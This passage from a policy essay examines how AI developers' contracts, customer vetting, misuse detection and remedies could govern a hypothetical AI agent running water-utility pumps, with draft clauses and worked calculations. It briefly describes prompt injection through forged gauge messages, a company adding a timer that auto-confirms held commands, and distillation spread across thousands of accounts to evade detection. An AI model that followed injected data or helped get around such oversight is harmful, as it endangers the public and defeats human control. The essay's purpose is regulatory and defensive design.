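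If the software company accepts the developer's terms directly, as it does with Claude on Bedrock, only the last handover can fail, and the share of utilities that receive the clause rises to 90 percent. A regulator should therefore try to shorten the chain before refining the rule's wording. If a software company leaves out the clause, every utility it supplies loses it, so the regulator should check the biggest sellers' contracts first. Utilities that receive the clause may still ignore it. If 80 percent of them comply, the rule works at only 58 utilities in 100 after three handovers.

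### A clause set for the water utility

The approval condition for the pump agent could become the following contract terms. The "operator" is the company that runs the water supply, and the "supplier" is whoever sells it the service. The time limits are placeholders.

> 1. Duty. The operator will let the service send commands to pumps or valves only if:
>
> (a) equipment that the service cannot alter holds any command, or series of commands, that would take pressure outside limits approved by the water safety authority;
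>
> (b) a trained person sees the expected effect of each held command before confirming or rejecting it, and nobody confirms commands in advance;
>
> (c) the pumps go to a predefined safe state if that person intervenes or the connection fails; and
>
> (d) the service acts without confirmation only to carry out emergency steps that the operator has already written down.
>
> 2. Flow-down. Every company that supplies the service for a public water supply will copy clauses 1 to 6 word for word into its contract with its customer, and will name the model in use. The developer may enforce clause 1 and clauses 3 to 6 directly against the operator.
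>
> 3. Records. The operator will record each held command, the person who decided on it, the time taken, the pressure that followed and every change to the limits, and will keep these records for two years.
>
> 4. Audit. On ten days' notice, or one day's notice after an incident, the operator will show the records to an inspector approved by the regulator and will demonstrate that the equipment holds a dangerous command. Tests needed to check compliance with clause 1 do not breach the developer's usage policy.
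>
> 5. Incident notice. If a command outside the limits reaches a pump without the confirmation that clause 1 requires, or someone disables the hold, the operator will notify its supplier and the developer within 24 hours of discovering it.
>
> 6. Consequence. If the operator does not correct a breach within 14 days, the supplier will stop the service from sending commands but will let it continue to read the gauges. A supplier that fails to do this may not sell the service to another waterworks until it does.

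The last sentence of clause 2 gets around privity by letting the developer enforce a contract it hasn't signed. Such rights are common in software contracts. For example, AWS's terms for Amazon Lightsail make Microsoft "an intended third-party beneficiary" of a clause about Microsoft software, with the right to enforce it.

The sentence about testing in clause 4 is needed because the developers' own policies leave it unclear which safety tests are allowed. Anthropic advises anyone who connects Claude to hardware to consider prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in the data take over the model, but it also forbids users to bypass its safeguards by prompt injection without authorization. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", although it allows model evaluation within the limits of its policy. A software company therefore can't be sure that it may send the agent a forged gauge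 message to test whether the agent opens a valve. Including the same sentence in the developer's own contract can give the company that permission.

Under Clause 5, the notice goes directly to the developer because passing it from company to company is slow. If the utility, the software company and the platform each had 24 hours to pass the notice on, the developer might not learn of the incident for three days. The developer would then have its own 72 hours to report under the approval condition, so the regulator might not hear until the sixth day.

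Clause 6 lets the utility keep the agent's monitoring when the agent can no longer control the pumps. That only works if the software company builds the agent so that commands can be switched off separately from monitoring. Adding this feature after a breach would take too long, so the regulator could check for it in the test before supply begins.

### What the existing contracts leave out

The table compares these clauses with Anthropic's usage policy and its 2025 terms on Bedrock, OpenAI's usage policies and its May 2025 Services Agreement, and the AI section of AWS's Service Terms.

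| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | A person who can stop the equipment, and independent limits | Human review of high-stakes actions | No safeguard; critical systems are "not intended" uses |
| Flow-down | Users must comply, but the customer need not put the policy in its contracts | The customer must not permit end users to breach the policies | The customer accepts the terms for each third-party model |
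| Records | None | None | Only for customers that want AWS to defend them against intellectual property claims |
| Audit | The customer must answer reasonable requests for information | None of the customer | None of the customer |
| Incident notice | Compromised or attacked accounts | Unauthorized access | None |
| Consequence | Suspension or termination, and the customer covers certain third-party claims | Suspension or termination, and the customer covers certain third-party claims | The customer is responsible for liability from critical uses |

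The developers are much better at writing duties than at checking whether anyone performs them. None of these contracts requires the utility or the software company to keep a record of what the agent did to the pumps. The audit clause in OpenAI's agreement lets customers request a report on OpenAI's own security once a year, but it gives OpenAI no right to inspect a customer.

Anthropic's terms are the most useful starting point because they require customers to answer reasonable questions about how they use Claude. On Bedrock, asking may be the only way Anthropic can learn about the pump agent, since it usually has no access to customers' inputs and outputs there, according to its *Service Specific Terms*. But Anthropic can't get the control room's logs this way unless the utility has agreed to share them.

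The lack of an incident-reporting clause is harder to excuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask customers in their contracts to report unauthorized account access promptly, but a software company that learns its agent has burst a water main doesn't have to tell either of them. Developers of models with systemic risk need such reports to meet their own duties under the EU AI Act. The clause would add little burden, and a regulator that can add only one of the missing clauses should probably choose this one, because a report of a burst main also gives the developer a reason to ask for the records.

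### Who writes the rules

Anthropic can change its terms on Bedrock, and changes take effect 30 days after it posts the new version. Its usage policy shows how much can change. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that, from 15 September 2025, the high-risk requirements applied only to output for consumers and not to dealings between businesses, so they did not cover an agent that a software company sold to a utility. The November 2026 version applies them to anyone who makes high-risk recommendations or controls dangerous equipment, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents the controls on physical actions as new. For about 14 months, a utility could have run a Claude-based pump agent without the independent limits that Anthropic now requires.

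The latest revision also relaxed some rules. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalized vote targeting and that journalism is no longer on the high-risk list. Anthropic had already narrowed its restrictions on political content in 2025, after users said the restrictions got in the way of legitimate work. The users may well have been right, but customers who find a rule inconvenient can complain to the developer or switch to another one, and the people the rule protects have neither option.

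Until October 2022, OpenAI had a much stricter rule that required companies building applications on its models to submit them and wait for approval. It dropped the wait that month, and in November it stopped requiring companies to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead. There may have been too many applications to review, but the public had no say in whether monitoring was an adequate replacement.

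Developers also use these documents to hold back competitors. OpenAI's current policy prohibits customers from using its models to help train models meant as "alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. The rule also covers customers who do this work for someone else, have someone else do it, or collect output for another purpose and later use it for training. The policy is much less detailed on critical infrastructure, which it names only as an item in a list. OpenAI's stated reason for the rule is that training on its outputs can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. That danger is real, but it also applies to models that don't compete with OpenAI's, which the rule doesn't cover.

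Anthropic's terms on Bedrock go further and prohibit customers from using the service to build "a competing product or service". If Anthropic started selling its own agent for waterworks, the software company's agent might breach those terms. A regulator should therefore keep its safety clauses separate from the developer's commercial restrictions. Otherwise, a developer could cut off a rival and claim that the conditions of its approval required it to do so.

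The best argument for private rules is that developers can write them quickly. Anthropic announced its controls on physical equipment on 8 October 2026, and they took effect five weeks later. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but its duties for deployers of high-risk systems won't apply to the utility until December 2027. Developers also know how their models fail. A legislature might well require human oversight of a water pump, but it is less likely to consider what the pump should do when the API stops responding.

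Private rules can also apply where the law does not. Anthropic's requirements depend on the harm the equipment could do to people, so they cover a small town's waterworks even if it isn't a critical entity under EU law or is in a country with no AI law.

These reasons support letting developers add rules, but not letting them remove a safeguard on which their approval depends. The approval condition could make the clause a minimum that the developer could tighten immediately but weaken only with the regulator's consent. To keep the regulator from blocking improvements through delay, the condition could treat a proposed change as accepted if the regulator had not objected within, say, 30 days. The developer would also have to send each change directly to the utilities, because a new version posted only on its website would have to pass through the same three handovers as the old one.

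## Vetting customers and detecting breaches

To enforce the pump clause, a developer must be able to identify the customer and know that the customer has broken the clause. It can check customers before giving them access and then monitor how they use the model.

Anthropic and OpenAI check customers most closely when those customers want help with cybersecurity or biology, where the same answer can help a defender or an attacker. The pump agent wouldn't need this check, because a request to start a pump doesn't look like an attack. But the utility might join one of the companies' vetting programs to test its control network for security flaws, and a regulator that wanted developers to vet waterworks could adopt the programs' methods.

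### Identity and location

Anthropic's usage policy forbids access from unsupported regions and bars banned users from returning through another account. Anthropic can apply those rules only if it knows who and where its customers are. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a researcher in an unsupported region whose connection appeared to come from the United States.

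Anthropic asks for more information from customers who do sensitive work. Its *Cyber Verification Program* requires an individual to show a physical government photo ID, and the individual may also have to take a live selfie. An organization must also give its legal name, address and registration number. A customer that uses Claude through a cloud platform must link its cloud account and prove that it administers the account. This gives Anthropic a direct relationship with a company it might otherwise know only through the platform.

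These checks will stop a casual impostor, but a registration number proves only that a company exists. Small security firms without stronger credentials must have been registered for at least a year, which excludes a company set up last month to pass the checks but doesn't establish what an older firm's staff intend to do.

### Declared use

Next, the applicant explains what it wants the model for. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the applicant's institutional mission. A vaccine institute that wants to study a virus easily meets this requirement, but a furniture importer would have to explain why it wants to do so.

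A developer can rarely verify a customer's statement about future use, but it can compare the statement with later traffic, and a lie in the statement can be a breach of contract. The terms in OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, an Albanian application page with its legal terms in English, treat false information as a material breach and require the customer to report any material change in its answers. An approval condition for the pump agent should require the same reporting.

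### Extra checks for cybersecurity and biology

Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but verified customers get looser safeguards. Anthropic divided that access into three tiers in October (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). OpenAI had created two tiers in August for Daybreak, its cyber-defense program (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). In the table, penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

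| Tier | What it allows | Who can apply | Checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Individuals and organizations | Identity check and a description of the work; target of two days for a decision |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and writing attack code | Organizations | Evidence of professional standing; up to 75 users |
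| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorized high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organizations | In-depth review with the US government; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work with general-purpose models | Individuals and organizations | Identity check, approved uses and legal attestations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security testing with specially trained models | Individuals and organizations | Identity check, approved uses and legal attestations |

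Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators of critical infrastructure, and running a waterworks doesn't by itself qualify a utility for Specialized Access. A utility with its own penetration testers could apply for Red Team Access. It would have to provide its listing in a sector registry, proof of a security program, the name of the testing team's leader, and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It would also have to show the team's competence, for example with professional certificates or a redacted test report. If the utility hires outside testers, the testing firm applies instead.

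All three Anthropic tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy. Vetting therefore determines which safeguards apply to a customer. The model page describes the recipients as vetted organizations, but the program's rules also allow an individual researcher with Defense Access to use Mythos. On 30 November, Anthropic extended access to verified public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

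In OpenAI's August test of advanced requests, such as ways around a login, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with its normal safeguards and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent. On that test, an attacker would have gained far more from Red access than from Blue, so it makes sense to focus most of the vetting effort on deciding who gets Red access.

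Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't loosen Claude's biology safeguards, so biology researchers apply separately through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. *Expanding support for scientists* described Anthropic setting up this kind of access with the US government and enrolling the first participants, while its Fable models still blocked professional biology and drug development queries. OpenAI has a separate biology form for organizations whose identity and affiliation it can verify, covering work such as vaccine development, public health and supervised teaching. It handles access to GPT-Rosalind, its most capable line for biology, separately from that form.

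### What the applicant promises

Many of the promises concern the theft of access, because a criminal who steals a verified firm's password gets the same access as the firm. Anthropic's Defense Access customers must attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 they may not use long-lived keys. The two higher tiers also require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September.

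OpenAI's biology terms also deal with dishonest employees. The customer warrants that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person who oversees use of the program. It must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or violation of the terms.

The developers' ordinary contracts lack such a clause, and a regulator could copy it almost unchanged for the pump agent. But the clause still relies on the customer to report itself, and OpenAI's cybersecurity terms give the customer a reason not to, because they contain the same uncapped duty to cover third-party claims as the ordinary contract.

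### Customers who serve other customers

The verification programs are much more cautious about companies that build products for others, like the software company in the pump example. By default, Anthropic's program covers only work on the customer's own systems. Each service or product that the customer offers to clients needs a separate approval, a security contact and sign-off from a company officer.

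Anthropic distinguishes these cases by how much access the client has to the model. It accepts applications for managed services, in which the applicant's staff run Claude and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It also accepts defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, if Anthropic can retain the data. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model.

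The rules on OpenAI's help page at first barred customers from extending cyber access to their own clients or building it into products. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* has since allowed approved partners to use the models in security products and managed services.

This brings back, for one sensitive field, the review of individual applications that OpenAI gave up in 2022. It is also the closest existing model for vetting the pump agent. The developer would approve the agent before the software company sold it, and might ask whether utility staff can change its instructions and whether an independent controller enforces the pressure limits. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week, so a similar review need not delay a product much. But the review would not cover the utility itself unless the software company had to collect the same information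 from each buyer.

### What the developer can see during use

When a customer calls the API directly, the developer can score each request for signs of misuse. Scoring requests individually misses many serious breaches, because each request is harmless by itself and the purpose is clear only from the whole series.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform to find such patterns, with exemptions for some organizations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that no employee can read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Thirty days is enough to study a burst of activity, but if someone spreads a project evenly over three months, no more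 than about a third of it will be in storage at any time, apart from material the system has already flagged.

Some business customers have a zero-retention agreement, under which the developer processes their requests without storing them. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that score requests. It may therefore know that an account triggered 12 warnings last week but be unable to read the requests that triggered them.

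Cloud platforms can also limit what a model's developer sees of its customers' use. Data from Mythos-class models on Amazon Bedrock stays in AWS, and Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of safety flags, which Anthropic's cyber program requires by default. For now, Bedrock customers can join the program only if they are exempt from data retention, which means nobody stores their prompts. Anthropic presumably already trusts these customers more than those whose prompts AWS stores for 30 days, who can't join. On Google's platform, the customer must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. According to the website Botcrawl, OpenAI has warned that it may restrict its more permissive models where it can see little of how they are used, including under zero retention and on third-party platforms.

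The customer's own users are even harder for the developer to see. If the software company runs 40 utilities through one account, the developer sees a single busy customer, and a breach by one utility makes up perhaps a fortieth of the traffic. The contract could require the software company to attach a code to each request that identifies the utility without naming it. The developer could then single out utility 17, and only the software company would need to know its name. Tom's Guide reports a similar problem in biology, where Anthropic found requests coming through a platform that served many life-science researchers.

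After an output leaves the service, the developer usually loses track of it and depends on the utility's log to learn what the pumps did. If the model wrote a control program that the utility runs on its own computer, the program could keep working for years without sending the developer a request.

### Why most alarms can be false

Rare breaches are hard to detect even when the developer can see the traffic. Suppose a developer has one million accounts, 1,000 of which break the rules, and its detector catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

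The detector finds 950 of the 1,000 offenders. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,000 innocent accounts, which is 9,990. Of the 10,940 flags, only 950 are right, or 8.7 percent. In general, if b is the share of accounts in breach, c the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of innocent accounts it flags, then:

share of flags that are right = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Catching more offenders would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the detector caught all 1,000, that share would rise only to 9.1 percent. Cutting the false-flag rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would instead raise it to 49 percent. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 9,500 innocent accounts.

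If the developer suspended every flagged account automatically, it would cut off more than ten innocent customers for each offender, possibly including waterworks. Human review is the obvious remedy, but at 15 minutes per flag, reviewing 10,940 accounts would take 2,735 hours. Repeating the review every month would require about 17 people working full-time.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they confirm 90 percent of the real breaches and 5 percent of the false alarms, the developer will suspend 855 offenders and about 500 innocent customers, so more than a third of the suspensions will be wrong even though a person reviewed every case.

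Busy accounts are also likely to be flagged by mistake. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless requests, and its errors are independent. A customer that sends 10,000 harmless requests, as the pump agent could in a week, then has a 63 percent chance of at least one false flag. If the developer suspended accounts after a single flag, it would soon shut down nearly every large customer. It needs to look for repeated or related flags instead, which is another reason to keep data for a while.

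Misuse is still hard to detect after customers are vetted, and vetting can even make it harder. Among 5,000 verified security testers, perhaps only five are misusing their access. But honest testers write attack code all day, so a detector might flag 20 percent of them. That would produce 999 false alarms, and only about one flag in 200 would be right. The declared use helps here because a reviewer can ask whether the tester had permission to attack that system, which the content of the request alone won't settle.

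The response to a flag should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A developer can block one answer, or send the request to a less capable model, on weak evidence because the inconvenience is small. These inconveniences still accumulate. After safeguards had flagged people asking about lab results and symptoms, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that reduced switches to a less capable model for biology questions by about 85 percent in the company's tests. A person should normally review the case before the developer suspends a whole account, unless the suspected harm is both imminent and grave.

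### Copying a model through many accounts

Breaches are hardest to detect from individual accounts when someone spreads them across many. One example is distillation, in which a company collects another model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Anthropic's usage policy forbids distillation without permission and also forbids coordinating several accounts to avoid detection.

Suppose a copier wants five million answers and opens 10,000 accounts under false names. Each account needs only 500 answers, which an ordinary customer might request in a few days, so a detector that judges each account separately would find nothing unusual. The developer can find the operation only by comparing accounts and noticing, for example, that thousands of them send nearly identical requests. Once the developer has identified one account, the others become much easier to find, so its odds are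 better than in the example of 1,000 unrelated offenders.

Copying matters even to a regulator with no interest in protecting the developer's business, because the copy comes without the original's contracts or approval conditions. A software company that switched its agent to the copy would escape the confirmation rule. The main defense is checking customers' identities when they open accounts, because by the time a pattern of copying is clear, the copier may already have most of the answers it wanted.

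### What published enforcement cases leave out

Developers publish some of what they find. In the biology case that Tom's Guide reports, Anthropic cut off researchers who had hidden both their location and the purpose of their work. This shows that Anthropic can sometimes uncover a breach that customers try to hide, but a single case that Anthropic chose to describe can't show how many similar projects went unnoticed.

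A count of banned accounts has the same weakness. If a developer announced 950 bans, the public couldn't tell whether there had been 1,000 offenders or 20,000. An increase next year might mean more misuse, a better detector or more mistaken bans. Counting accounts is also misleading because one copier with 10,000 accounts would outweigh thousands of separate offenders. The 85 percent fall in biology switches is more informative because it shows how a safeguard affects users, but it doesn't show whether the new version also stops fewer dangerous requests.

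Regulators could ask for figures that are harder to report selectively: how many flags a person reviewed, how many suspensions the developer reversed on appeal, how long breaches lasted before anyone noticed, and whether the detector or an outsider found them. Outsiders can be an important source of detection. For example, an earlier Anthropic safety report describes paying other firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked credentials and ways around its safeguards.

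None of those figures shows how many breaches were missed. A random audit of unflagged accounts could easily miss them too, because in the example only 50 offenders remain among 989,060 accounts. An inspector who examined 1,000 of those accounts would have about a 95 percent chance of finding no offenders.

Planted tests would work better. The regulator could have testers open 200 accounts and break the rules in harmless ways agreed in advance, without telling the developer's monitoring staff which accounts were the testers'. If the developer caught 150, its detection rate for that kind of breach would be about 75 percent, give or take six points. That rate would be a poor guide to how well the developer catches offenders who behave quite differently from the testers, so the regulator would have to keep changing the tests. Developers don't promise complete detection. OpenAI warns in *Request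 Daybreak Access* that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

### Privacy and closer monitoring

Business customers have good reasons to dislike monitoring. A law firm's prompts may contain its clients' secrets, and a bank may have legal limits on who can see its data. The developer may also sell a competing product. Anthropic conceded in a risk report that its 30-day retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", as quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

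Both companies have designed systems that look for patterns without letting their staff read the content. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storing the data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's automated system searches a rolling window of traffic and sends alerts to the customer, whose staff review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to staff the alert queue. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 still describes the system as forthcoming.

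OpenAI's version, previewed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), also sends the customer the full alert. But OpenAI receives the category and severity of the suspected misuse and can use them to decide whether to act. The customer may share more information if it wants to appeal.

The difference matters most when the customer is the offender. An alert to the software company works well if a thief has stolen its key, but if the company's managers have decided to sell the pump agent without the confirmation step, the alert goes to the people who made that decision. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain whether Anthropic would learn enough to step in. OpenAI's arrangement is the better starting point for an approval condition because the developer at least finds out that something may be wrong.

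However, a flag's category alone is weak evidence. If fewer than one flag in ten is right, a developer that sees only "critical infrastructure, high severity" can't tell a burst water main from a badly worded maintenance report. It also can't carry out the human review that would protect innocent customers. Closer monitoring and fairer treatment sometimes both require somebody to read the record.

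That person need not work for the developer. The contract could give the customer a few days to explain a serious flag. If the explanation was missing or unconvincing, the contract could let an independent reviewer read the relevant records under a duty of confidentiality and tell the developer only whether a breach had occurred and how serious it was. For the water utility, the records would be a few hours of gauge readings and commands. These could help a saboteur but contain few private details, so the case for letting an outsider read them is much stronger than for a law firm's files. A regulator should therefore set the level of monitoring by the use and the harm it could cause, and shouldn't demand the same access to every customer's records.

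## Acting against a customer that breaks the terms

Suppose the software company learns that utilities dislike paying someone to watch the pump agent at night. It adds a timer that confirms every held command after 60 seconds and sells the new version to 40 utilities, all through one account with the model's developer. An operator at one waterworks tells the developer about the timer. The software company accepted the developer's terms, including the pump clause, so it has broken its contract.

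| Remedy | Who can use it | How fast it works | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Anyone who learns of the breach | The same day | The company ignores it |
| Throttling (slowing the service) | Developer or platform | Minutes | The harm doesn't depend on the number of requests |
| Suspension | Developer or platform | Minutes | The company switches to another model |
| Termination | A party to the contract | At once, or after up to 30 days | The company corrects the breach in time, or switches models |
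| Damages | A party that can prove a loss | Months or years | A cap on liability, or a company with no money |
| Injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) | A party, or someone with a separate legal right | Days or weeks for a temporary order | A judge who thinks money is enough, or a defendant the court can't reach |

### Steps that need no court

A warning is easy to send, but its wording matters. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, either side can end the contract for a material breach if it gives notice detailing the breach and the other side doesn't correct it within 30 days. An email that describes the timer, cites the pump clause and sets a date for removing the timer probably starts the 30 days, but one about "concerns over your use" may not. Warnings can work even on companies that would win in court. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms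 of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) observe that corporate users may follow terms to avoid a long and costly lawsuit.

Throttling is a poor response to the timer. If the agent sends one request a minute for each of the 40 utilities, the account sends 40 requests a minute. If the developer limited the account to four, each utility would get one answer every ten minutes, and the agent would be running pumps on old gauge readings. Throttling makes more sense against a company that copies the model's answers in bulk, because the harm comes from the number of answers it collects.

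Suspension is the developer's strongest tool. Anthropic may suspend all or part of the service if it "reasonably believes" that a customer or one of the customer's users is violating the usage policy, and it promises only reasonable efforts to give written notice. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement is gentler on end users with their own accounts. OpenAI asks the customer to suspend the offending user and steps in only if the customer doesn't do so promptly. That procedure doesn't fit this case, because the software company is the offender and the 40 utilities share its account. It would work well if one utility had tampered with the agent.

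Anthropic can terminate the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, so it never has to prove that the timer was a breach. OpenAI's general termination clause allows it to end a solvent customer's contract only if the customer commits a material breach and doesn't correct it within 30 days. The software company could remove the timer on day 29 and bring it back in the spring. A drafter can prevent this by allowing immediate termination for a second breach within a year.

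Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer must also immediately pay whatever remains of any minimum spending commitment, unless it ended the contract because OpenAI breached it. A software company that had promised to spend $500,000 and had spent $200,000 would owe $300,000. Its managers may worry more about that bill than about a claim for damages.

### When the waterworks lose the agent

If the developer suspends the account at 3 a.m., the timer stops, but so does the agent at 40 waterworks. Some waterworks will have staff who can take over in minutes. Others may have sent their night staff home because of the timer, in which case the breach has made a sudden cut-off more dangerous.

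A rough calculation can show when a short delay is safer than a sudden cut-off. Suppose the timer gives each utility a 1 in 1,000 chance of a burst main each day, or 0.04 expected bursts a day across the 40 utilities. Suppose also that a sudden cut-off would cause an equally serious failure at one utility in 50, or 0.8 expected failures in all, and that an orderly change to manual control would cause none. The developer could then spend up to 20 days (0.8 / 0.04) arranging the change before the expected harm from the delay exceeded that from a sudden cut-off. If thieves had taken over the agent and the daily risk at each utility was 1 in 20, the developer would have less than ten hours.

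Clause 6 of the pump terms would stop the agent's commands and leave its monitoring on, but the developer sees only text and can't easily tell which requests lead to commands. The contract could require the software company to use one API key for those requests and another for the rest. The developer could then revoke only the first key. A dishonest company could send commands through the second key, but it would have trouble claiming that was a mistake.

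Customers can also lose a model without breaking any rule. In June 2026 a US export order forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, and a US legal-technology firm with Canadian developers sued the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Under Anthropic's current terms, a customer in that position would have little claim against the company. Anthropic can suspend or end the service immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service, and it accepts no liability for losses from a suspension. A waterworks that uses a model therefore has another reason to keep a way of running its pumps by hand.

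Anthropic's terms give a suspended customer few ways to object and no special appeal. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to restore access after the customer corrects the problem. If they can't settle a dispute within 45 days, either side can take it to arbitration. A single arbitrator decides the case, in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK and in San Francisco for everyone else. The customer can ask a court for an order in the meantime, but a judge has little reason to keep the service running for long because Anthropic may end the contract on 30 days' notice anyway.

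OpenAI promised in its *Business Terms*, since replaced, to make reasonable efforts to let customers resolve a problem before it suspended their access. In the May 2025 agreement, it promises to try to notify the customer first, unless there is good reason not to wait, and to help restore access afterwards.

The utilities have even less protection, because they have no contract with the developer. An approval condition could require the developer to give written reasons within 24 hours and to have someone who didn't make the decision review it within three days. The utilities should be able to give evidence in that review, because they know whether they can run the pumps by hand and the software company has an interest in claiming that they can't.

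### Why damages fit badly

Damages cover the claimant's own loss. If the timer floods a town, the residents and the utility lose the most, but the claim under the developer's contract belongs to the developer.

Suppose the timer confirms a bad command, a main bursts and 200 homes flood, each suffering $40,000 of damage. The utility spends $1.5 million on repairs. The developer spends $60,000 on investigating the accident and loses $250,000 in sales because of the publicity. The software company paid the developer $30,000 in the previous 12 months.

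Anthropic's liability clause excludes lost profits and lost business and caps the remaining damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's May 2025 cap is also 12 months of payments, but it doesn't apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. OpenAI can also claim lost profits when a customer breaches its policies. The table shows what each developer could recover for its own losses, assuming the timer counts as willful misconduct.

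| Loss | Who suffers it | Amount | Under Anthropic's clause | Under OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Developer | $60,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Lost sales | Developer | $250,000 | Nothing | $250,000 |
| Repairs to the main | Utility | $1,500,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Flooded homes | Residents | $8,000,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | | $9,810,000 | $30,000 | $310,000 |

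Under Anthropic's clause, the developer recovers about 0.3 percent of the total loss. The case would cost far more than $30,000 to bring, so a sensible developer wouldn't bring it. If the timer earned the software company an extra $400,000 a year, the company could pay the maximum every year and still keep most of the extra money.

OpenAI's clause allows a larger claim, but only if OpenAI can prove willful misconduct, and the software company will insist that it thought the timer was safe. Without that proof, OpenAI's claim is also limited to $30,000. A machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, indicates that the version dated 1 January 2026 keeps the 12-month cap.

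Such caps are common. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined the terms of 86 AI tools and found that most sharply limit what injured users can recover. They worry about users with claims against AI companies, but a cap that protects both sides, like Anthropic's, also limits what the company can recover from a customer that endangers the public.

As in OpenAI's agreement, Anthropic's cap doesn't apply to the customer's duty to cover third-party claims. Anthropic's terms apply that duty to claims related to a customer's inputs or to violations of listed documents, including the usage policy. A drafter who puts the pump clause in a separate document should add that document to the list.

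The contract could instead set a fixed sum in advance, such as $50,000 for each utility that receives an agent without the confirmation step. The timer would then cost the software company $2 million. American courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is out of proportion to the claimant's likely loss, and the developer's loss may be small. English courts ask more broadly whether the claimant had a legitimate interest in performance. A developer whose approval depends on the pump clause has a good argument that it had such an interest. The contract would also have to exempt the fixed sum from the cap.

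### Asking a court to stop the timer

An injunction is a better fit, since a court can order the software company to remove the timer. Anthropic's terms let either side ask for one without going to arbitration. The developer would normally have to persuade the judge that money couldn't compensate for the harm.

OpenAI's agreement contains useful wording for this, though only in its confidentiality clause. Each side accepts that damages alone wouldn't be a sufficient remedy if it leaked the other's secrets. The clause on usage restrictions has no such sentence, and a drafter could add one:

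> The parties agree that sending unconfirmed commands to a public water supply would cause harm that damages cannot repair, and that the developer may ask a court to stop it.

A judge could still refuse, but the software company would have to argue against its own contract.

The order would help only until the software company moved the agent to a competitor's model, which the first developer's contract probably doesn't cover.

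### Reaching the utility

Now suppose the software company removes the timer, but engineers at one utility write a script that clicks "confirm" for them. The developer can have the utility's access switched off, but it usually can't sue the utility, because the utility never promised the developer anything.

The developer can enforce the contract between the software company and the utility if those two agreed that it could, as clause 2 of the pump terms provides. If a contract has no such wording, courts look for evidence that the parties meant to give the developer that right. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts in which the buyer agrees to be "bound by the most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. Anthropic could argue that such a buyer owes it a duty directly. But the clause doesn't expressly let Anthropic sue, and many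 contracts contain a standard sentence that rules out third-party rights. If the utility's contract has one, the drafter must exempt the pump clause from it.

Even if the developer has an express right, the utility can normally raise the same defenses it has against the software company, including any liability cap in their contract. The right also depends on which country's law governs the utility's contract. English law has allowed third-party rights by statute since 1999, while Irish law, which governs Anthropic's own contracts with European customers, has traditionally been stricter. The drafter should check the governing law before relying on the clause.

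A direct contract avoids these problems. Anthropic (2024) made one with customers of Google's Vertex platform, much as it does on Bedrock. But the platform's customer in this case would be the software company, so the utility would need its own agreement. To secure it, the agent could withhold its first command until a manager at the utility had accepted the pump clause.

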